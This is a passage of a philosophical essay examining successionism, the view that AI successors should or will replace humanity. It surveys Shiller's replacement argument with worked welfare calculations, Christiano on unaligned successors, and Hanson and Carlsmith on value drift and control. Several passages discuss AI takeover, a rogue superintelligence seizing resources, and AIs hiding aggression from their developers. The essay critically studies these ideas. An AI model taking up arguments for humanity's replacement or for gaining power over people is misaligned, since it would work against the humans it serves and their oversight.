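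Kulveit doesn't claim that this refutes successionism. He calls the view false and dangerous, but puts his arguments against it in an appendix. One of them is that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is bad form to speculate about opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that Kulveit could have written much the same post about AI safety. Another commenter gave an example, citing the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI risk because it makes them feel they possess a momentous secret. Kulveit partly agreed, saying that he had similar worries about how belief in AI doom spreads and that he should have used several examples instead of one. But he did not accept that careful reasoning explains much of successionism's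 success. He argued that ethics is so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any view they already hold.

Ngo's objection is good, and it also applies to those who accuse critics of technology of simply disliking new things. A belief may be true whether it is comforting or frightening. Kulveit's explanation works better for the spread of successionism than for its origin, since Moravec published *Mind Children* when builders had little dangerous AI to feel guilty about. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among people who build advanced AI than among people who understand it equally well but work on something else, which a survey could test.

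## Derek Shiller's argument for replacing humanity with artificial beings

Derek Shiller, a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, makes the most careful argument for successionism in his 2017 *Bioethics* paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He thinks people will one day have a choice about whether machines inherit the future, while Sutton says machines are bound to. Shiller thinks the decent thing would be to let humanity die out so that artificial beings with better lives can have the planet's resources.

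### The premises

Shiller does not number his premises, but his argument needs six.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. The builders could fairly easily leave out human failings such as ageing and cruelty, so these beings could live much better lives than humans do, and on fewer resources.
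3. Resources are finite, so the land, energy and materials that sustain humans are not available to artificial beings.
4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. It makes no moral difference whether a future generation consists of flesh or silicon.
6. Humanity could die out at comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.

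If all of this is true, then once such beings are possible, people should arrange for humanity to die out and devote its resources to them.

Shiller assumes his claims about what people will be able to build, though a footnote gives a brief reason to expect artificial minds. If neurons control our behaviour and artificial parts can do what neurons do, someone could build a being that acts as we do, and it would be hard to deny that it has experiences too. He expects such a being to be happier than humans because evolution selected our ancestors for survival rather than well-being, while an engineer starting from scratch would have no reason to include ailments such as arthritis.

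Shiller defends the principle about future generations at more length, starting from a case that most people agree on. It would be wrong to keep warming the planet for our own profit if this made life far worse for people in 200 years. But a big change in energy policy would also change who meets whom and which children they conceive, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would never have existed in the cooler one. They cannot complain that continued warming made them worse off. If it was still wrong to keep warming the planet, Shiller reasons, it was wrong because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. He concludes that we have the same reason to choose a better future when we could have one.

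This argument is clever, but there is another explanation of why warming the planet is wrong. Perhaps we owe our descendants a decent life, which a ruined climate would deny them. Someone who believes this can condemn pollution without accepting a duty to supply the best lives that technology allows, much as parents can have a duty to feed a child without having a duty to raise a prodigy. Shiller adds that nearly every large policy does both good and harm in the far future, so we could hardly act at all unless benefits could offset harms. That seems right, but benefits can offset harms even if we have no duty to pursue every benefit.

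The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. Shiller extends this idea by treating artificial and biological beings as morally equal, and asks why the choice should be limited to biological children.

### Dying out without killing anyone

Shiller rules out replacing humanity by force or suicide. He imagines people choosing artificial offspring instead of biological ones, or each human generation being much smaller than the last. He says the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial offspring for company. He does not go so far as to call this replacement an obligation, and he would not bar anyone from having children.

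These limits matter because killing takes a life from someone who has it and usually wants to keep it, while a couple who decide not to have a child take nothing from anybody, since no such child exists. Someone who would fight to the death against a machine takeover could therefore have no objection to Shiller's version, provided that everybody really did choose it.

Some people would probably refuse to limit their families so that humanity could die out. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would disappear in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But if one religious community of a million people declined to take part and doubled every 25 years, it would reach eight billion in about 325 years. A government could prevent this only by interfering with people's freedom to have children, and if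 it sterilised the community, it would be forcing replacement on it without killing anyone. Shiller therefore probably can't both preserve reproductive freedom and count on extinction.

Shiller also underestimates how much the living would have to give up. For many people, forgoing children and grandchildren would be the greatest sacrifice of their lives. Shiller could answer that this is still *comparatively* small because every later generation would benefit, and he does say that a perpetual utopia would strengthen the case. But if the benefits accumulate forever, almost any sacrifice is comparatively small, including the violent ones he excludes. He avoids this conclusion by requiring that humanity be able to die out in relative comfort, but whether that is possible depends on how badly people want descendants.

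### Eight billion lives against eighty billion

How much the argument depends on consciousness is easier to see with numbers. The following ones are invented for illustration. Suppose that the Earth could support either 8 billion human lives at 50 units of welfare each or 80 billion artificial lives, also at 50 units each. The human population has a total welfare of 400 billion units. The artificial population has 4,000 billion if its members are conscious and, on the simplest assumption, none if they are not. Let p be the probability that they are conscious. Expected total welfare then favours replacement when

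p × 4,000 billion > 400 billion,

that is, when p is greater than 10%.

The artificial beings in this example are no happier than humans but need fewer resources. If they were also twice as happy, as Shiller would expect, replacing humans would break even at a 5% chance that the beings are conscious. Someone who cares about average rather than total welfare would see no benefit in replacing people with equally happy beings, however many there were.

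The threshold looks less reasonable given what can go wrong. At p = 11%, someone who maximises expected total welfare would replace humanity despite an 89% chance of leaving a planet on which nobody feels anything. If the artificial beings might also be conscious but miserable, at minus 50 units each, the chance that they are happy has to exceed the chance that they are miserable by ten percentage points.

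Even someone willing to gamble on replacing humanity should first try to find out whether the artificial beings would be conscious. If the chance that they would be is 11%, replacing humanity at once has an expected value of 440 billion units. If researchers could settle the question beforehand, people would replace themselves only if the beings were conscious, and the expected value would be 11% of 4,000 billion plus 89% of 400 billion, which is 796 billion. For a successionist who cares about welfare, a test for consciousness would therefore add 356 billion units to the expected value.

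Shiller has since worked on this problem with Duffy and other colleagues. Because experts disagree about which theory of consciousness is right, their *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines a range of leading theories into one probabilistic assessment. They find that the evidence is against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and that it is much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in simpler AI systems. A low probability of consciousness in today's models does not refute the replacement argument, which is about beings that people would design to be conscious, but it does count against replacing humanity with systems like today's models.

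Even if the beings are conscious, it may be unclear how many there are. Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, compares identical copies of an AI to the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. Shredding 999 of them would not be a cultural catastrophe, because the play would survive. If ten identical copies of a mind count as one life, the 80 billion artificial lives in the example count as only 8 billion, and replacement gains nothing even if they are certainly conscious. But copies of a play feel nothing, and ten copies of a mind in pain may well be ten times as bad as one.

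### If possible beings have no claim to exist

The calculation changes on the person-affecting view that Bostrom also considered, which gives merely possible people no claim to be created. None of the 80 billion artificial beings exist yet, so their 4,000 billion units give no reason to create them. Many people alive now want children or want humanity to continue, and on this view their wishes decide the matter, whatever the value of p.

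The person-affecting view is a weak defence of humanity. Future humans do not exist yet, so it gives no more reason to create them than to create machines. If everyone now alive lost interest in having children, a person-affecting theorist would have no objection to letting humanity end. The view is also no protection for humans once artificial beings exist, because those beings would then have interests like anyone else's. If a company built billions of conscious machines without asking anyone, it would change what people owe and to whom.

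Shiller dismisses the view that we owe little to future generations as extreme and held by few. He has a point, since a strict person-affecting view also makes it hard to say what is wrong with warming the planet when the warming changes who is born. But the climate case is not quite like his, because some humans will almost certainly live on a hotter Earth whatever we do, whereas artificial beings will exist only if someone builds them. It is reasonable to feel more responsible for the quality of lives that are coming anyway than for lives we could decline to start.

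### Room for both

The argument for replacement also depends on the two populations competing for the same resources. If the Earth could support both at once, the total would be 4,400 billion units, and removing the humans would lower that total.

If humans and artificial beings do compete for resources, the total view favours giving everything to whichever population produces more expected welfare from them. But keeping some humans lowers total welfare very little. If the artificial beings are certainly conscious and humans keep 1% of the resources, 80 million people can go on living, and the total falls from 4,000 billion to 3,964 billion, a loss of 0.9%. Even a slight concern for diversity, or for what people want, would justify that loss. Shiller accepts a version of this. He thinks artificial beings could be more varied than people, but says a token number of humans could remain in small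 communities for diversity's sake. Keeping some humans also ensures that someone can still enjoy life if the machines turn out to feel nothing.

Humans might keep much more than a token share if there is room elsewhere. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually let wise, well-tested AIs make most high-stakes decisions, and suggests a deal in which present human values govern our own region of space while AIs fill distant regions with as much value as possible. A reader of *Why I am not a successionist* proposed similar terms, with the border a billion light years away. Another reader replied that ordinary people do not want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of somebody else's utopia.

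That reply is right that the real difficulty is enforcement. People who control 1% of the resources, or even a billion light years of space, would depend on the goodwill of neighbours who control everything else. Coexistence removes the moral case for extinction, but it works only with AIs that keep their promises, so anyone who prefers it has to solve much of the alignment problem first.

### Successors as insurance

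Shiller would replace a healthy humanity, whereas Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI* (*Philosophy & Technology*), suggest building successors only if humanity is dying anyway. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that losing them would be a loss for the universe. But if runaway climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, they think people should try to pass on some of what was valuable.

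Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot learn to imitate her sick daughter in case the girl dies. They imagine humanoid robots that learn a person's memories, manners and affections in the same way. There could not be billions of these robots, so someone would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to keep. Lavazza and Vilaça would leave this to a machine-learning algorithm because they doubt that people could agree. The robots would probably not be conscious, but they could act well towards one another and add to knowledge, and they might one day restart biological life from chemicals.

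In the worked example, this changes the alternative to artificial beings from 400 billion units of human welfare to none, so even a 1% chance that they are conscious would be worth having if it required no sacrifice. That makes the insurance policy much easier to accept than Shiller's proposal. Panickssery, who passionately opposes successionism, also thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly inevitable.

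The philosopher Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that artificial successors would work as insurance against human extinction when it was most needed. AI could itself cause extinction. Bostrom argued that almost any superintelligence would try to acquire more computing power, whatever its final goal. The successors would also need computing power to run, so a rogue superintelligence might take the resources they depended on.

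Lavazza and Vilaça anticipated this problem and offered two answers. The first is that a large enough network of successors might thwart the rogue system. Erler replies that such a network would be a friendly AI powerful enough to stop a superintelligence, so it should be able to save the humans as well. Creating successors would therefore help against this danger only if people had already found a way to prevent it. The second answer is that the rogue AI might itself be a kind of "super-successor", since humans made and educated it. Lavazza and Vilaça compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had good descendants as well as bad ones. Erler finds this unlikely. He gives the example of a system that infects everyone with cancer because its makers asked it to find a cure quickly, and nothing about such a tool suggests that it would carry on what was good about people.

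Erler's objection defeats the policy only if AI causes the extinction. It does not apply to the slow climatic disaster that Lavazza and Vilaça mostly have in mind, and Erler agrees that making no plans for the worst case could be irresponsible. His other doubt applies whatever the cause of extinction. He asks how many people would choose extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker who unknowingly writes brilliant novels that no conscious being will ever read. He suspects that very few would, and that a planet of unconscious robots would be much the same on a larger scale. He concludes that the proposal makes most sense as a case for building conscious successors, which would bring back the uncertainty about whether they were in fact conscious.

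### Which AI would be a good successor?

Shiller assumes that builders can give artificial minds whatever traits they like. In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Paul Christiano considered AI whose makers have failed to give it the traits they wanted. He treated it as an open question which of these systems, if any, people should be content to see inherit the universe.

Christiano called an AI a good successor if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has no value, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI's. His rough guess was that unaligned AI, by flourishing in its own way, might recover about a quarter of the value that people would lose by failing to align it. He added that more thought could lower the estimate to zero or raise it above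 90%.

Christiano also argued that Shiller conflates whether an AI's experiences matter with whether it wants good things. A conscious machine might deserve kind treatment and still have goals that would ruin the universe. Over billions of years, those goals would matter far more than the feelings of the first generation. Successionists often compare AI to children, but Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare it to a corporation, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. He also feared that developers would learn to make such systems so appealing that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

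This makes the threshold in the worked example harder to reach. Suppose the artificial beings have a 50% chance of being conscious and, if they are, a 15% chance of having goals that lead to a future as good as the one described. Suppose also that every other outcome is worth nothing. The combined chance is then 7.5%, which is below the threshold.

Christiano did not think that every unaligned AI would be a bad successor. In a thought experiment that he admitted was implausible as a plan, people simulate the evolution of a civilisation and then give it control of the real world. If its members had a history much like ours, it would be odd to insist that we deserved the universe and they did not. Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile implies that few AIs would be good successors. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* attributes such pessimism largely to the stereotype of a machine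 whose only goal is to make paperclips. That criticism is fair, but the picture of AI as our gifted child is also a stereotype. Christiano still preferred aligned AI, because it would leave people free to think longer before doing anything irreversible.

### Is it speciesist to prefer one's own kind?

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery rejects replacement without claiming that humans are better than their possible successors. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She prefers her own kind as she prefers her own family, and she would not kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She does not ask anyone else to prefer her family to their own, so she sees no need for an impartial reason for this preference.

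She would accept descendants who differ from us as much as we differ from our ape ancestors, as long as each generation endorses the next. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

Panickssery says that biology has hardwired her preference for humans, but this is a weak defence. One reader replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. The defence should depend on whether people still endorse the preference after thinking about it. Most do endorse favouring their families, but a species is not much like a family, because nearly all of its members are strangers. A racist could also use the same defence and say that he merely prefers his own kind.

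An example from Scott Alexander helps to tell the two apart. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they have hopes and dreams like ours. Alexander bets that even Larry Page would take humanity's side. He thinks calling this speciesist would be very strange, like calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that the rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of the two civilisations.

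This is a good answer to conquest, but Shiller has already ruled out conquest. For a closer test, suppose the aliens come in peace, explain that they are happier than we are and need less land, and politely ask us to stop having children. It seems permissible to refuse. Now suppose humans are the happier and more efficient visitors, asking the aliens to die out. Someone who thinks only humans may refuse is a speciesist, but someone who thinks the aliens may refuse too is applying a rule that doesn't mention any species, namely that a people may carry on even if others could make better use of its home.

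Panickssery's position can pass this test, since she expects others to prefer their own families. But the rule gives humans only a right to continue, not a right to mistreat existing conscious machines or claim the whole universe for themselves. Anyone who used a preference for humanity to excuse those things would be favouring their own species in the way that campaigners against animal cruelty object to.

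Hendrycks defends partiality on different grounds. In his ethical theory, an agent adds up everyone's well-being after multiplying each individual's by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how closely connected that individual is to the agent. Utilitarians give everyone a 1, and egoists give everyone but themselves a 0. Hendrycks thinks the right numbers lie in between and depend mainly on shared history, so a parent may save her own child before two strangers. He also applies this to public officials. The mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels bliss, however intense, because the mayor's duty is to an existing community.

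In the worked example, if the artificial beings are certainly conscious, replacement would still be a mistake for anyone whose average connection to them is less than a tenth as strong as their connection to future humans. Since the theory does not mention species, it is not speciesist. For the same reason, it gives humanity weaker protection than Panickssery would like. An AI that had lived with a family for forty years could matter more to them than a human stranger on another continent, and artificial beings who grew up among people might eventually pass the one-tenth threshold. Hendrycks welcomes some of this, and wants society to admit AIs only as fast as it can make them part of its common life.

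### Which premise can a transhumanist deny?

Shiller's argument is awkward for transhumanists who reject succession, because they already accept much of it. Many hope to upload their minds, so they can't easily claim that a computer could never be conscious or that a silicon mind matters less than a biological one. They also agree that ageing is a defect that evolution left behind.

Yudkowsky would deny that it is fairly easy to build artificial beings whose lives go well. His objection is a good reason not to try soon, but it is about engineering, and Shiller's moral argument would be as strong as before if someone solved alignment.

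A more distinctively transhumanist answer is to improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that human bodies are hard to repair and that even perfect humans would need a lot of farmland. Uploaded humans, however, would need none. If posthumans could live nearly as well as artificial beings on the same resources, replacing them would bring no great improvement, and his principle would no longer apply. But this answer protects only people who agree to be enhanced. By the same reasoning, those who prefer to stay as they are ought to be replaced by the enhanced, which is an uncomfortable result for a movement that promises everyone a free choice.

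Transhumanists could also reject the duty to create better lives, though this would be hard for Bostrom. His argument in "Astronomical Waste" depends on the value of possible future lives, most of them simulated, and Shiller could ask why the ancestors of those beings need to be human. If Bostrom replied that merely possible beings have no claim on us, he would have to give up his own argument too.

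Of Shiller's premises, transhumanists can most consistently deny that humanity could die out with little harm to the people alive at the time. His plan relies on people dying of old age and leaving no human children behind, but transhumanists want to abolish old age. At the yearly death rate that Bostrom expects after superintelligence, about 0.07%, a childless population of 8 billion would take more than 30,000 years to disappear. Shiller says that we need only have "the grace to step out of the way", but people who do not age could speed up the process only by dying while healthy and giving up centuries of life, which he does not ask of anyone.

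This protects people who already exist, but it does not show that they may go on having human children when artificial ones would be happier. To justify that, transhumanists would need something like Panickssery's preference for her own kind. Those who have always said that only the mind matters, not its body or ancestry, will find it hard to explain why they have such a preference.

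## Robin Hanson's charge that fear of AI is fear of the future

Robin Hanson thinks many people who fear AI prefer their own kind, as Nina Panickssery openly does, but don't notice the preference and mistake it for an argument about risk. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher who has written about the far future for decades, so this version of the nostalgia charge comes from inside the transhumanists' circle. According to Miller's *Rifts in Rationality*, some essays in Yudkowsky's best-known collection first appeared on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias.

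Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about AI since 2008. In their debate, later published as a book, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool whose costs fall so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries, and asks what could persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might take over in roughly this way, a scenario they call "foom". Hanson has put the probability of foom at much less than 1%. *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013) explains that he expects people to learn to copy human brains into software, and the cheap copies to transform the economy.

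### Descendants who become strangers

Value drift is change in what people or their descendants care about that does not come from better reasoning. Hanson expects a great deal of it with or without AI. Anthropologists have shown that human cultures can differ widely, and over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. At fifty times the present pace, an 80-year life would span as much change as 4,000 years would now. People's great-grandchildren might seem as foreign to them as the pharaohs' subjects seem to us, and both generations would be alive at the same time, with the younger holding most of the power.

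Such descendants would be "unaligned" in the sense that worries AI researchers. Hanson thinks the foom scenario adds little to this. In that scenario, the descendants would be made of metal and mathematics, the change would come faster, and a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect older people's property. He doubts that the material matters much and finds the speed implausible. In *AI is Acceleration*, he adds that descendants have always changed their priorities and eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with their ancestors. He expects AIs, which he considers our literal descendants, to do the same unless we acquire "unprecedented powers" over them.

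The rise of farming supports part of this. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, grew more numerous and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Early farmers were also sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. Most people would probably not have chosen this way of life for humanity, but competition spread it across most of the world.

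Hanson blames much of the alarm about AI on a general fear of change. He says that people who are indifferent to the future become uneasy once someone describes it in plausible detail, and he thinks they would have voted against most of the changes that produced the present. This may be true of the public, but it doesn't explain Yudkowsky well, because he spent years trying to bring superintelligence about. Hanson also makes the other part of the nostalgia charge, that critics judge the future by the standards of the present. This is harder for Yudkowsky to answer, because he judges the future by values extrapolated from people alive today.

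All past drift in values happened to creatures with much the same brain, which weakens the comparison between AI and ordinary drift. Ancient Egyptians had very different ideas about kings and gods, but they loved their children and enjoyed music and beer. Their example is evidence that values can move a long way within a certain range, but it is little evidence about minds outside that range. Yudkowsky could therefore fear AI more than future humans without favouritism. This answer is awkward for a transhumanist, though, because gene therapies, implants and uploading would remove the shared biology that has limited human drift. Anyone who wants them has to hope that people will make the changes carefully and check the results.

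AI could also end value drift. Assadi points out that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, error correction could preserve their goals exactly, and someone could reset any system whose goals had shifted. If so, AI might let one generation permanently set the values of every later one, which would make it more than a faster version of the usual future. That would be a new reason to care who builds it and what they want.

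### Why workers don't kill the retired

Hanson's essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), explains why he expects AIs to be tolerable neighbours. He compares the fear of AI to "othering", which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination. People do this when they expect a conflict and think they will do better by refusing to trade or negotiate. He thinks the last few centuries have shown that trading with enemies usually works better.

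Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AIs, under pressure from competitors and the law. He thinks that if an AI misbehaves, its maker and customers will usually suffer most of the harm, which gives them a reason to test it thoroughly. He also expects AIs to think roughly like humans, because their makers will design them to fill jobs humans used to do.

Some people object that only morality keeps the strong from robbing the weak, and that AIs may have none. Hanson answers that working adults could kill all the retired people today and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval. They also have reason to fear that one successful seizure would make it easier for others to do the same to them.

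This is a good explanation of why workers leave retired people alone, but it may not extend to AIs, because AIs don't expect to become human the way workers expect to grow old. A precedent for robbing humans would frighten AIs only if they thought others might later use it against them, and they could easily distinguish robbing humans from robbing AIs.

One reader defended Hanson in the comments on Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. The reader argued that clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they banded together, but they don't think of themselves as a side, and AIs might not either. The reader added that each AI a plotter approached could reveal the plot. Another reader replied that this assumes there are many reliably aligned AIs, and that without them the outcome might look much the same to us even if the AIs never united.

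Humans could lose their central place in civilisation without anyone breaking the law. To take invented figures, if AIs started with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 15% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of everything in about 42 years. Hanson accepts that humans might lose their central place, and notes that many critics would object even if the AIs had earned their position fairly. He recommends insurance that would pay out if machines suddenly took most jobs. He also opposes enslaving any AI that might resent it, because a slave revolt could be terrible and owning AIs would be worth little. They would multiply so easily that their wages would stay close to the cost of running them.

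Hanson adds that copied human brains would weaken many of these fears, at least for people who, like him, see such copies as far more human than other AIs. This is odd, because he also doubts that it matters whether our descendants are metal or flesh. If a copied brain is reassuring because it works like a human mind, it is reasonable to worry more about a machine that does not.

### An argument that proves too much

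Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) directed the argument at Yudkowsky and Soares the day their book came out. In his paraphrase, they argue that evolution gave people a taste for ice cream and for sex with contraception, which would have been very hard to predict. Similarly, nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful, and most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us. They add that happy minds are rare among possible minds, so a future run by AI would contain little of value.

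Hanson thinks this reasoning would condemn any descendants who have changed. He divides all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be stronger, so by the same reasoning they will kill us and we must prevent them from existing. But he points out that "we" will have changed too, so he concludes that neither group will be happy and it hardly matters who wins.

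An unsigned comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* compares minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, but an engineer can still change an engine's design without ruining it. Similarly, people who enjoy life can deliberately create others who enjoy it. This is a good answer for changes that somebody directs. But it also implies that undirected change would eventually ruin the engine, and Hanson's point is that most cultural change has been undirected. Anyone who gives this answer therefore has to worry about undirected change in human culture as well as about AI.

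Hanson doubts that joy is rare, that training tells us nothing about what an AI will want, and that people lose all influence over AIs early on. Two readers disagreed about the second point when the review appeared on another forum in January 2026. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolved creatures have crude detectors for things that helped their ancestors, and a new product can set these off. On this view, developers might foresee similar errors in AI. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning would not have predicted peacocks' tails, chess or monasticism. We may be able to know that training will go wrong without knowing how. That would refute the claim that training tells us nothing, but it would not be enough to make an AI safe.

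### Which differences are worth fearing?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers Hanson in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays on how agents with different values should treat one another. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson argues that people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone and more likely to create a worthless future. Hanson holds that neither belief is true, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism.

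The conclusion follows if the beliefs are false, but Carlsmith disputes that they are false. He notes that Yudkowsky doesn't object to silicon minds as such, and argues that some differences justify fear. If Bob enjoys murder, it isn't bigoted to keep him away from power. Everyone draws such lines, accepting that we may eat apples but not babies, and own laptops but not slaves. Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals usually appeal to something both groups share, such as the ability to suffer, so they too rely on a view about which differences matter.

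Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too fast from claiming that AIs will fit into human jobs to claiming that they will have human values. An employee can be polite to customers all day without caring about them, and may behave differently after winning the lottery. Maarten Boudry offers a more hopeful comparison in a passage that one reader quoted in reply to Hanson. He notes that people have bred most dogs to be friendly, and that companies now select for friendliness in AI. But dogs never became clever enough to hide their aggression from breeders. Carlsmith also doubts that laws and social pressure would continue to protect humans if AIs had most of the hard power. He calls Hanson's case under-argued, which is fair, though he doesn't try to refute it in detail.

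### Would Aristotle regret our values?

Carlsmith is more interested in the claim that human descendants will become alien to us even without AI. Suppose they would drift so far that we would find their world worthless even if we fully understood it. Hanson takes this as a reason to stop singling out AI. But discovering a second threat to the future isn't usually a reason to stop worrying about the first. If drift really would make the future worthless, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to want more control over it.

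Hanson argues that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us, so perhaps we should not force ours on our descendants. Carlsmith replies that this gladness proves little, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad nobody had stopped us. He thinks we should instead ask whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad they had not controlled us.

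Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature. If we could explain to him why he was wrong, he might change his mind. In that case, preserving slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards, and we should leave our descendants free to correct us too. But he might hear all the arguments and still be horrified. Then the failure to control us was a disaster from his point of view, and we risk a disaster from ours if we leave our descendants equally free. Hanson seems committed to the second possibility, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed, but that possibility supports controlling our descendants.

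Even if Hanson is right about what changed people's values, Aristotle might not be horrified by the result. He remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Machinery may have done more than argument to end slavery, but he might still approve of abolition once he understood it. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how appalled the Greeks would be. But if values drifted without reasoning to guide them and still ended up somewhere the Greeks could accept, that was partly luck, and our descendants' values may not end up somewhere we could accept.

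One could also defend Hanson by appealing to fairness. On this view, each generation is free because its ancestors failed to control it, so it owes the next generation the same freedom. The rule is attractive, but it would be hard to apply to descendants who wanted to kill their ancestors.

Hanson also has a standard of his own, which is whether a culture can survive. He worries that modern culture is drifting in ways that make it less able to sustain itself, so he does not defend drift as such. In an interview with The Trajectory, Faggella's podcast, he warned that the present world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor. Survival is a weak standard for a civilisation, though, because one that had lost everything we love could meet it.

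How people shape later values also matters. Hanson has accused people who want aligned AI of favouring lobotomy and mind control. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duty, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. He admits that training an AI today is less innocent than this, since developers repeatedly alter a system that already exists. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, he said that much of what developers do to AIs would be unacceptable if done to humans. But developers can't avoid the problem by leaving an AI's values alone, because training has to reward something.

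### How distrust becomes a wish for control

Carlsmith rejects much of Hanson's argument but shares some of the unease behind it. He calls the outlook that troubles him "deep atheism". Deep atheists, like other atheists, don't believe that a good God arranges the world, but they also don't expect nature or intelligence to produce anything good on its own. Carlsmith finds this attitude in Yudkowsky's examples of nature's cruelty, such as old elephants that starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Yudkowsky's distrust of intelligence rests on the orthogonality thesis. On this view, most ways of arranging matter are neither good nor bad, so a good future needs somebody with the right values to steer it.

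Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks who that somebody could be. He applies Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile to people. Two people may agree about nearly all ordinary choices, such as giving to charity and not robbing the poor, because they formed their moral views on similar cases. But if a superintelligence searched every possible arrangement of the galaxies for the one that the first person's values rank highest, the result would be nothing like those cases, and the second person might see no value in it. For example, someone who wants to maximise pleasure and someone who wants to minimise suffering would both treat a toothache. With unlimited power, the one who wants to maximise pleasure would fill the universe with bliss, while the other might empty it of life.

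Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content to repeat the best experience for ever, or to live in a convincing simulation. Yudkowsky gave both as examples of futures that have lost almost all their value, so by his reasoning these friends should not be trusted with the universe. If even small differences in values are fatal, you can trust only yourself, and not even yourself tomorrow, because a book you read tonight might change your mind. Carlsmith stresses that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view. Yudkowsky can avoid it by assuming that most humans would agree closely enough after reflection, but Carlsmith thinks this assumption is convenient and still needs a defence.

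Value may not be so fragile. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace, who observes that a face without a nose looks nothing like a face, but that programs trained to imitate faces almost never leave out the nose. AIs trained on human behaviour might similarly avoid the sudden, total losses in Yudkowsky's examples.

Transhumanists who worry about AI risk are in particular danger of sliding towards control. Carlsmith pointed out in his lecture that religious believers have reason not to want AI to kill everyone, and so do solipsists, who think nobody else exists. Neither group needs deep atheism to hold that view. The pressure towards control comes from caring about what happens to billions of galaxies and expecting some mind to rearrange them all. The greater the possible value, the more of it a small mistake would lose, and the stronger the reason to keep everyone else from having control.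 Bostrom's remedy for harmful competition was a single decision-maker at the highest level. Assadi also lists world government among the few things that could stop competition from determining the future, but warns that trying to prevent this may be hopeless or create serious new risks.

C. S. Lewis made a related complaint in 1943, that what people call man's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Carlsmith, who discusses Lewis in *On the abolition of man*, takes seriously the concern that alignment seeks too much control over future values. But he doesn't conclude that deep atheism is false, because a true belief can also tempt people to do terrible things.

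### Neighbours who like paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith looks for a remedy in the rules liberal societies already use. He imagines kind, scrupulously law-abiding people who want to spend their money on paperclips, which they keep in boxes in their garages. Most of us would find this hobby pointless but wouldn't think we had a right to stop it. Under liberalism, people must respect one another's boundaries but can want different things.

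Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip lovers are unusually productive and honestly acquire most of the world's wealth. Everyone else stays safe and has plenty of room, but nearly all the resources of space eventually become paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but that it is very different from murder and would not justify the same response. We may use force against somebody who is trying to kill us, but if they merely have worse taste, we may compete with them for an empty galaxy and not attack them for wanting it.

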